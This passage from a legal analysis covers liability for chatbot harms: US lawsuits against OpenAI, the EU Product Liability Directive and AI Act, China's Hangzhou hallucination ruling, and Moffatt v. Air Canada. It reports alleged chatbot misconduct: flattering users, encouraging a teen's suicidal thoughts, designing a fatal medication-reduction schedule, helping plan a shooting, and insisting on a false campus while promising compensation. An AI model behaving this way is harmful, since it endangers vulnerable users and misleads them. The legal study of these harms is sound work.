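The widow of a bystander killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI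 In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's position on foreseeability is stronger than Character Technologies' in *Garcia*, since a crime against strangers is further removed from the product than harm to its user. It would weaken if the chat records showed that OpenAI's systems had flagged the plan.

In April 2026, a woman sued, saying that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge found the threat plausible enough to order OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs within days. Courts can grant that kind of protection without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

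Other plaintiffs sue over advice that ChatGPT gave. The Florida pastor whom Tone mentions says its guidance led him to delay care. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They accuse it of in effect practising medicine without a licence, which treats the chatbot like a professional service. These cases are the closest to Martin's warfarin question. They are harder to present as design cases than Raine's, because the plaintiffs complain only of wrong answers and *Winter* is an obstacle to such claims. Their best argument is probably that OpenAI could have built in a check for dangerous questions about medicines, as Martin might argue.

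### The attorneys general

State governments have largely avoided the classification problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite OpenAI's age ratings of 12 and 13, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the model's flattery and imitation of emotion. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

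This approach targets OpenAI's own statements about ChatGPT rather than the chatbot's output. The First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech, such as a false promise in an advertisement, and a state seeking penalties for deception usually doesn't have to prove that the promise caused a particular death. But a company can avoid future claims of this kind by promising less, without making its chatbot safer. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the states' suits by early December.

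### Two tests for a defective design

If the families persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product, they still have to prove it was defective. The California Supreme Court set out two ways to do so in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Jurors can apply the test without expert evidence, and they may agree that no parent expects a homework tool to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could point to its disclaimers and to the common knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, but people who know that a chatbot gets dates wrong do not necessarily expect it to endanger them. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) is a more serious obstacle, because there the California Supreme Court reserved the test for cases that jurors can resolve from everyday experience.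 OpenAI would argue that jurors cannot judge from everyday experience how a model should balance warmth against caution across thousands of messages.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. In California the plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the Restatement of 1998, which many states follow, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test, so the same chatbot could be defective in one state but not in another.

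Alternative designs are fairly easy to demonstrate for software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, which suggests that the company could measure the problem and reduce it. The plaintiffs can also compare ChatGPT with other chatbots or with its own earlier versions. It is harder to prove that an alternative would have been better overall. A chatbot that stops talking whenever somebody mentions despair would fail people like Martin, who may have nobody else to tell, but one that interrupts too rarely is dangerous. A jury hearing about one death would see the harm from too little caution but not the many users whom a stricter system would have turned away.

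The choice of court also affects which evidence plaintiffs can use. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar them from using improvements made to a product after an injury as proof of a defect, but California allows this in strict liability cases under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A safeguard that OpenAI added after Soelberg's death could therefore help Adams's estate in state court but not Soelberg's in federal court.

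### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Causation is probably the hardest element in the suicide cases. Suicide has many causes, and people who are already lonely or ill may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Sewell had a diagnosed disorder, though his mother says the app caused it. OpenAI similarly points to Adam Raine's earlier history.

Drug litigation deals with this problem by requiring scientific evidence that a product can cause the type of harm at all, and then proof from the plaintiff that it did so in the particular case. For chatbots, there is little evidence on the first point. A company could compare how often users of different model versions show signs of crisis, but plaintiffs can get those data only through discovery. Plaintiffs have unusually good evidence on the second point. The family of a boy who watched violent films cannot know what he thought while watching,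 but a chat log records what a user wrote, what the chatbot replied and what the user wrote next.

The plaintiff must also connect the injury to the specific defect. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes Zane Shamblin, whose parents blame GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide. He was 23, so an age check would not have helped him. A teenager might have lied to pass one, and a company can argue that a crisis message would have had no effect on someone who had already ignored several. Warning claims have the same difficulty. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway accepted that at the first stage, but Garcia would have had to prove it at trial.

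Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, one that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions where the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse, or where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Plaintiffs therefore have reason to argue that the chatbot altered the user's mental state over months, not only that it failed to help at the end.

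The need to prove causation conflicts with the line between design and content. The best proof that a chatbot caused a death is usually what it wrote, but the more a family relies on particular sentences, the more its case resembles *James v. Meow Media*. If the family relies only on age checks and training rewards, the link to the death weakens. Judge Conway avoided this conflict by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design. That was enough to let *Garcia* proceed, but at a trial OpenAI would say that every chatbot conversation is possible only because of the design.

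### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Senator Hawley, who had earlier tried to remove Section 230 immunity from generative AI, introduced the bill in September 2025. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue under it. Companies that deploy another firm's model would be liable mainly if they substantially changed it or deliberately misused it. Terms of service could not waive users' rights under the Act, and states could adopt stricter rules.

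OpenAI could then no longer defeat a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The bill would also help users with psychological injuries, since it covers mental anguish as well as bodily harm, whereas ordinary strict liability mostly compensates physical injury and property damage. A plaintiff alleging a defective design would generally have to identify a reasonable alternative, so the risk-benefit dispute would remain. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove causation.

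Congress can call a chatbot a product, but if the chatbot's output is protected speech, courts would still examine under the First Amendment whether a damages award punishes the company for an idea. Martin's claim about the ibuprofen answer would be easier to bring under the bill, because a federal statute could override the reading of tort law in *Winter*, though not the free-speech concerns behind it. The voters who received the slanted answer about hospitals would still have no claim. Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

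## The EU Product Liability Directive and the newspaper health tip case

The AI LEAD Act would classify chatbots as products under American law. The EU has already passed a similar rule for software, which applies from 9 December 2026. Whether that rule covers bad advice depends partly on how courts read an earlier judgment about a newspaper health tip on horseradish.

### The horseradish poultice

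On 31 December 2016 a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a tip for easing rheumatic pain. The columnist, a member of a religious order with expertise in herbal medicine, recommended covering the sore area with grated horseradish, but the column gave the time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain.

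She sued the publisher, KRONE-Verlag, and lost twice. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a newspaper containing dangerous advice is a defective product. If it was, the publisher would face strict liability for the misprint.

In June 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a health tip about horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a summary for the press, explains that a product is defective when it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, which judges assess from the product's own characteristics, such as its presentation and use. The tip concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The judges classified the tip as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The EU's 1985 product liability law did not cover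 services, and the separate legislation that the European Commission proposed for them in 1990 never became law. The publisher, the printer and the columnist were therefore not strictly liable, though the reader could still sue under national rules that require fault.

Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, agrees with the judgment. He notes that a newspaper could still be defective if its ink or paper caused a skin reaction. He adds that the publisher's editorial control over the column, or lack of it, makes no difference, although it would matter in media law. Machnikowski's *Product Liability for Information products* also accepts the result, but not all of the court's arguments. Mantrov cites one contrary view, from a 1998 article in which Gerald Spindler suggested that a publication's contents could be a product but admitted that most scholars disagreed.

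The reader lost because the European judges distinguished goods from services, whereas the mushroom foragers in *Winter* lost because the American judges worried about discouraging authors. A chatbot company could therefore use the KRONE judgment by arguing only that answering questions is a service, without claiming that its replies are speech.

### Software becomes a product

The 1985 law defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, adds raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. The preamble to *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) names AI systems and includes software used over the internet or by subscription. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a software-based service would therefore be of little use in Europe. The directive also covers free chatbots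 if a company supplies them commercially, but not open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity.

The Directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A firm that puts its own name on a chatbot built with another company's model is also a manufacturer, and if the model was the defective part, an injured person can seek full compensation from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

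The same paragraph of the preamble states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", so product liability should not apply to the content of media files or e-books, or to the mere source code of software. This extends the KRONE result from paper to digital text. But digital manufacturing files, such as the design for a 3D-printed part, are products, because they control a machine that makes a physical object.

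The Directive excludes information only in its preamble. The binding articles list software as a product and do not mention information. EU courts use a preamble to interpret the articles but not to contradict them, so judges will have to distinguish software from information.

### The same tip from a chatbot

Suppose Martin asks his chatbot about his sore knee, and the reply recommends applying horseradish to it for two to five hours. He follows the advice and burns his skin.

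The company would argue that the reply is information. Like the newspaper reader, Martin was hurt by following words, and those words were about horseradish, not how to use the chatbot. Mantrov partly supports this argument. Writing while the Directive was still a proposal, he predicted that the newspaper case would end the same way under the new law, whether the paper was printed or electronic. The company could add that it would be strange if a sentence made a chatbot company strictly liable but not a newspaper's website. But Mantrov does not discuss chatbots, and he leaves the treatment of devices that contain digital content to later studies.

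Martin would argue that the software is defective and that the reply is only how the defect caused harm. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) takes this view of Replika, a companion chatbot whose users complained of unwanted sexual remarks. It argues that the revised Directive could cover these remarks as a defect in the chatbot's design or learning algorithm, and that the number of complaints suggests a flawed design rather than isolated incidents. Replika's remarks were also only words, so this argument would fail if every reply counted as information.

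*Unsettled Law* (2024), which is about American law, gives a reason to treat chatbots differently from books. Judges have asked only whether a book is readable, which is its intended purpose, not whether its contents are accurate. But a book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot adapts its answers to one person and may produce what that person seems to want. Users usually cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer.

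Two passages in the Directive's preamble support Martin. One recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Under the other, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm. In the newspaper case a person made the mistake and the paper only printed it, whereas a chatbot's software generates the reply itself. The company could respond that these passages are about software that controls cars or heating systems, and that the sentence about information is the more specific rule.

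Both readings are plausible, and no court has yet had a chance to choose between them. A sensible approach would be to ask where the mistake came from. If the chatbot found the column through web retrieval and quoted it exactly, the case is very close to the KRONE judgment. If the column said minutes and the model wrote hours, the software turned safe advice into dangerous advice, and it seems artificial to say the product played no part. The hardest case is a model that learned the misprint from its training text. The columnist made the original mistake, but the company decided to let its system answer medical questions without checking its answers.

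The software reading is more convincing for the harm caused by Martin's months of nightly conversations. As in *Garcia*, he could blame the system's design rather than a single reply, and he would not have to overcome the First Amendment.

### What Martin would have to prove

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is safety, not usefulness, so a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong may be a poor product without being defective. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children.

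A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would probably help the company less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters*. But the public does not necessarily expect a general-purpose chatbot to always be right. Martin's case would be stronger if the company had promoted the chatbot as a source of health advice.

Strict liability is most useful where nobody could have predicted the reply. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that departs radically from its purpose and advises a patient to self-harm. The maker would probably not be negligent, because the system acted autonomously, but under the Directive the maker could not escape liability merely because the behaviour was unexpected.

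Martin would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The company may even have to compile new documents from its records. The court must then presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

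- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- Martin shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent his kind of injury.
- Martin shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must also presume causation. In technically complex cases, if Martin would face excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, he need only show that it is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

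These rules could help most with causation, which is probably the hardest element for the families suing OpenAI to prove. In the EU, they could request the company's data, and if the causal link was still too difficult to prove, they could rely on a presumption by showing that the link was likely. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, which might include private messages, and a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly to blame.

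The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Hallucination and flattery are well-known problems, so this defence looks weak unless the manufacturer can describe the defect much more narrowly. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if it came from software the manufacturer still controls. Terms of service cannot exclude or limit the liability.

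### The injuries that count

The Directive covers only three types of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Martin's burned knee is clearly a personal injury, and so is bleeding caused by ibuprofen. To claim for his despair, he would need medical certification of psychological damage that affected his general state of health and could require treatment. Depression might qualify, but loneliness or estrangement from his children alone would not. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Even so, psychological harm is easier to claim under the directive than under ordinary American strict liability.

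The builder's harm is not on this list if he loses only his reputation and customers. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is money lost without an injury or property damage, such as the income from contracts that Wolf River says it lost. The Directive also compensates only natural persons, so the Munich publishers could not have used it. The builder might have an argument if the accusation made him clinically depressed, but the company would again reply that the accusation was information.

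Voters who received the slanted hospital answer have suffered no injury, property damage or data loss, so they have no claim under the Directive, however the courts interpret "software".

### New products and national laws

The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Directive originally set the start date a day later, but a correction changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under the 1985 law, which in Mantrov's view does not cover software. Martin could lose because his chatbot came out in November.

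He could answer that the company has substantially modified the chatbot since then, which would make it a new product under the Directive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a test for this from the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules. An update counts if it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the company makes the updated product available. The test was designed for firmware updates and separate software patches. Chatbot companies adjust their systems often, and a company that anticipated those adjustments could argue that none of them created a new product. A new model released under a new name would more clearly be a new product.

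A directive also needs national legislation. By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith. Of the other 24 member states, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bringing the number of countries with laws to at least four. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

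Austria, where the horseradish case began, was not among them. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although a consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until parliament acts, an Austrian user would depend on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national wording allows.

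The national laws will also differ a little. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which could help users of companion chatbots. Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this wording, because the Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient.

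### The AI Act as a safety law

The Directive provides compensation after an injury, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent injuries. *AI Agents Under EU Law* places the Act in the New Legislative Framework, the system of EU rules under which manufacturers check that goods such as toys and machinery are safe before selling them. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. These duties depend on the system's level of risk.

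| Level | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| High risk | Listed uses, such as systems intended to influence how people vote | December 2027 |
| High risk | AI in regulated products, such as certain medical devices | August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, which must make clear that the user is talking to a machine | August 2026 |
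| Minimal risk | Most other software, such as spam filters | No specific duties |

The two dates for high-risk systems are new because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also bans AI tools that create fake nude images, starting 2 December 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing for serious risks.

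The ban on manipulation looks relevant to Martin's evenings with the chatbot. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

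The bans do not require intent to harm, since a harmful effect can be enough. But flattery that emerged from training is not obviously a "purposefully manipulative" technique, and a regulator would have to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted. That may be possible if Martin stopped taking his medicine or broke off contact with his children at its urging, but it would be difficult if he only became more hopeless.

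A slanted answer about hospitals is even harder to fit into the ban, since a changed vote does not cause the voter significant harm in any ordinary sense. The high-risk category for election influence applies to systems intended for that purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot is not one. False accusations against a builder are also mostly outside the Act. It requires labels on AI-written text about matters of public interest, except text under editorial responsibility, but that rule does not require the text to be true.

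As the Munich court held, the Act gave the publishers no claim of their own. It can still help an injured person indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defectiveness under the Directive. If a regulator found that Martin's chatbot had illegally manipulated its users, he could try to rely on that finding, though the company might dispute that the ban is a product safety requirement. The presumption can also apply to a product that lacks legally required means of recording its operation. The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delays that requirement until at least December 2027, so this ground is unavailable for most chatbots and not yet available for the rest.

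### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, together with the new product rules, to help people who must prove fault. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes its main tool, a presumption of causality. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant EU or national law, that the defendant's negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the negligence caused the output.

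The proposal would have suited Martin's case if a court treated the horseradish tip as information. He would then need a fault-based claim under national law, and the hardest part would be linking one sentence in one reply to something a developer did months earlier. The proposal might also have helped the builder, because it left the kinds of damage that count to national law. In most cases, though, it would not have supplied the missing proof of carelessness, and it would not have helped the voters.

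The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). People whose injuries fall outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on national law, which varies across the 27 member states. In Germany, the builder could still seek an order like the one the Munich publishers won, but he would have to claim his lost income without the presumption.

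## The Hangzhou ruling that a chatbot is a service

The EU's new rules treat software as a product, but China's Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, has held that a chatbot is a service. A user misled by a hallucination therefore has to prove that the company was careless. The court announced the judgment on 29 December 2025, and newspapers reported it in January 2026 as the first of its kind in China.

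### A campus that did not exist

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026), an account for the Chinese courts' newspaper, describes a user surnamed Liang who registered with a general-purpose chatbot app in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When Liang objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After he gave it admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

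Liang sued, but asked for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the company owed him the compensation its app had promised. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the full judgment was not public in February, so accounts of the reasoning rely mainly on the court's summary.

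### Whether the promise bound the company

Under Chinese law, a promise is binding only if it expresses the intention of a person, a company or another organisation that the law recognises. A chatbot is none of these, so the judges held that it could not make a promise itself or deliver one as the company's agent.

The court also found that the promise did not count as the company's own, because the company had not used the model to convey an offer and had never said it would honour whatever the model wrote. Common opinion and business custom did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise either.

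This reasoning would not protect every company. An online shop that instructs its chatbot to offer refunds is using the model to convey an offer. The promise made to Liang was more like the one in another Chinese story, recounted in Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. An AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing, but the deal never happened.

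### The case for calling it a service

The court rejected strict product liability and applied the general rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, which requires fault. It pointed out that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI calls these systems services, and it gave four further reasons:

- A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard that an inspector could apply.
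- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The company cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will write.
- Strict liability could overburden companies and hold back the industry.

A judge named Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, defended the ruling in the same newspaper. He argued that traditional products have fixed functions and risks, whereas each chatbot reply is a unique response to an open-ended request and cannot be fully reproduced.

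The argument about inspection is reasonable for facts, since nobody can test a chatbot on every campus in China. But Chinese regulators do assess chatbots before release, and according to *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026), the company's completed safety assessment counted in its favour. The argument about danger holds for an invented campus, which is fairly harmless, but not for the advice Martin got about ibuprofen.

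The argument about control is harder to assess because the Munich judges also relied on control but reached nearly the opposite result. They held Google responsible for its overviews because nobody else could influence the algorithms. Under fault-based liability, courts can still hold a company responsible for patterns of error if they examine its testing.

A better argument for the service category is that the required care can vary with the task. The same chatbot may write a birthday poem and then answer a question about warfarin, and a single safety standard would be too strict for the poem or too lenient for the medical question. Courts already hold accountants and surgeons to different standards. The service category puts users at a disadvantage, though, because they must prove that the company was careless without being able to see its records.

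China's highest court has since adopted the same starting point. In guidance dated 7 September 2026, reproduced in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court tells judges to require fault unless a statute says otherwise. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, explains in 法治网's *规则转译* (2026) that product liability still covers physical AI products such as self-driving cars, because they act directly on people and property, while generative AI mainly outputs information. That distinction suits Liang's case but would leave Martin worse off, because he can bleed as badly from a wrong answer as from a faulty machine.

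### The three duties of care

Liang said the error had cost him the chance to apply and had forced him to spend money on checking the facts and suing. The court treated these as purely financial losses. If he had suffered an injury to his body, property or reputation, the harm itself could have suggested that the company had acted unlawfully. For financial loss, he had to show that it had broken a duty of care, and the court listed three:

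- **Illegal content:** the company must strictly review output for harmful material that the law prohibits.
- **Warnings:** it must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. When a question concerns somebody's safety or property, it must give an explicit warning at that moment.
- **Reliability:** it must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to make answers more accurate.

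The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court concluded that the company had been careful enough.

CTILS reports that the reliability duty generally requires a chatbot to reach only the market's average level, so an industry that neglects a precaution could lower its own legal standard. American judges rejected that approach in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when they held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios even though most tug owners did not supply them. The Hangzhou court did require more of services for health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. China has also had separate rules on human-like chatbots since July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*).

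Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he had no evidence that he had missed an application or spent extra money. The court also found that the false campus information had not materially affected his decision. Like Riehl, the journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI*, he did not believe the answer and checked it. CTILS therefore leaves open what a court would require if a hallucination seriously harmed a child, an elderly person or someone with a mental illness.

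Martin would have a better case. He believed the ibuprofen answer and was injured, and under the duty to warn, a standard notice at the bottom of the screen would probably not be enough for a medical question. He would still need to prove that the company failed to give a warning or take a precaution that it should have.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian passenger had already won a case about a misleading chatbot in February 2024, when British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small claim *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. On the day of a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but the reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to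 Toronto and back and applied within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused.

To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had been careless in making the statement, and reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones.

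*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited authority. In a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada supplied neither its contract terms nor any information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been a scripted program. Rivers therefore had no reason to consider how far a company can control a language model.

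Both cases depended on fault, so the difference between products and services does not explain why Moffatt won and Liang lost. Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought tickets, while Liang argued with his chatbot and looked up the answer. Moffatt could also prove the loss with receipts and a fare that an airline employee had quoted by phone.

The remaining difference is that Air Canada's chatbot described the company's own refund policy, while the Hangzhou developer's chatbot had to answer questions about everything, including a university the developer had nothing to do with. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against a single page, and customers can reasonably expect a company to know its own rules. If the university's own admissions chatbot had invented the campus and an applicant had paid to travel there, the applicant's claim could succeed under the Hangzhou court's reasoning.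 A passenger who asked a general-purpose chatbot about Air Canada's refunds would have a harder case than Moffatt.

The promise of 100,000 yuan complicates this comparison because it was about the company's own affairs. However, Liang had done nothing in reliance on it except sue, which weakened his claim.

### A content producer in the eyes of the state

Chinese regulators hold the same companies to a much stricter standard on prohibited content. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the main internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Article 9, quoted in the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), gives providers "responsibility as a producer of online information content".

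Chinese law previously separated content producers, who are directly responsible for what they make, from platforms, which are liable only for violations they knew or should have known about. The Measures give chatbot companies both roles. As producers, they are responsible for the text their chatbots generate. Like platforms, they must stop and remove illegal content when they discover it, retrain the model to keep it from recurring, and report the incident to regulators.

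Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system, content that damages the country's image, pornography, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Mills reports that 796 generative AI services had completed national registration by February 2026.

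The Measures resemble media law because they regulate what a company puts before the public, but officials enforce them, and they don't set out when an injured user can sue. The Hangzhou court connected this regulation to private lawsuits by holding that companies have a duty to review illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that this is a duty to achieve a result, so a company is at fault if its chatbot generates prohibited material. For accuracy, the company only has to make a reasonable effort.

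### Notice from the people it defames

Under Article 7 of the highest court's guidance, a model's builder becomes liable for generated text that harms someone's reputation or privacy if that person notifies the builder and it doesn't take timely action, such as stopping the model from repeating the text. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. This rule is close to Volokh's proposal for American law.

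*AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (钟, 2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, justified the rule by saying that companies cannot predict, review and block every infringing output in advance. The drafters borrowed the rule from the law on internet intermediaries, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (人民法院报, 2026). Judges may still hold a company liable without notice if the violation was obvious. Chinese law can therefore treat a chatbot company as a content producer in relation to the state, a service provider in relation to its users, and something like an intermediary in relation to the people it defames.

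The chatbot's builder could still win such a case, but 第一帮帮团's *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？* (2026) reports that the search company Baidu lost a suit after its AI invented a prison sentence for a lawyer, despite arguing that hallucinations are hard to avoid. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu (2026) would go further and presume fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about somebody, so the company would have to prove it had been careful.

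### The effect on lawful speech

Strict duties on prohibited content and mild duties on accuracy together give companies a reason to block lawful speech. If a chatbot criticises a government policy and officials decide that the reply was prohibited, the company is at fault however careful it was, whereas it risks almost nothing if the chatbot refuses to discuss the policy. The Measures let users complain to regulators about violations but provide no procedure for contesting a refusal.

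One technical defence of this arrangement is that software can recognise a forbidden subject more easily than a false statement. But, as in Keene's case, a filter that broad would also remove permitted statements. The court's argument that companies cannot foresee what their models write also applies to political replies, yet companies are not excused for those.

The Measures address influence on public opinion more directly than any American or European claim that Martin or the builder could bring. They do so by letting officials decide which influence is harmful. If a user in Hangzhou asked about hospital policy, the Measures would not require the chatbot to present the government's critics fairly, and the company would have good reason to leave them out.

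## Whether a chatbot provider is a media service under EU law

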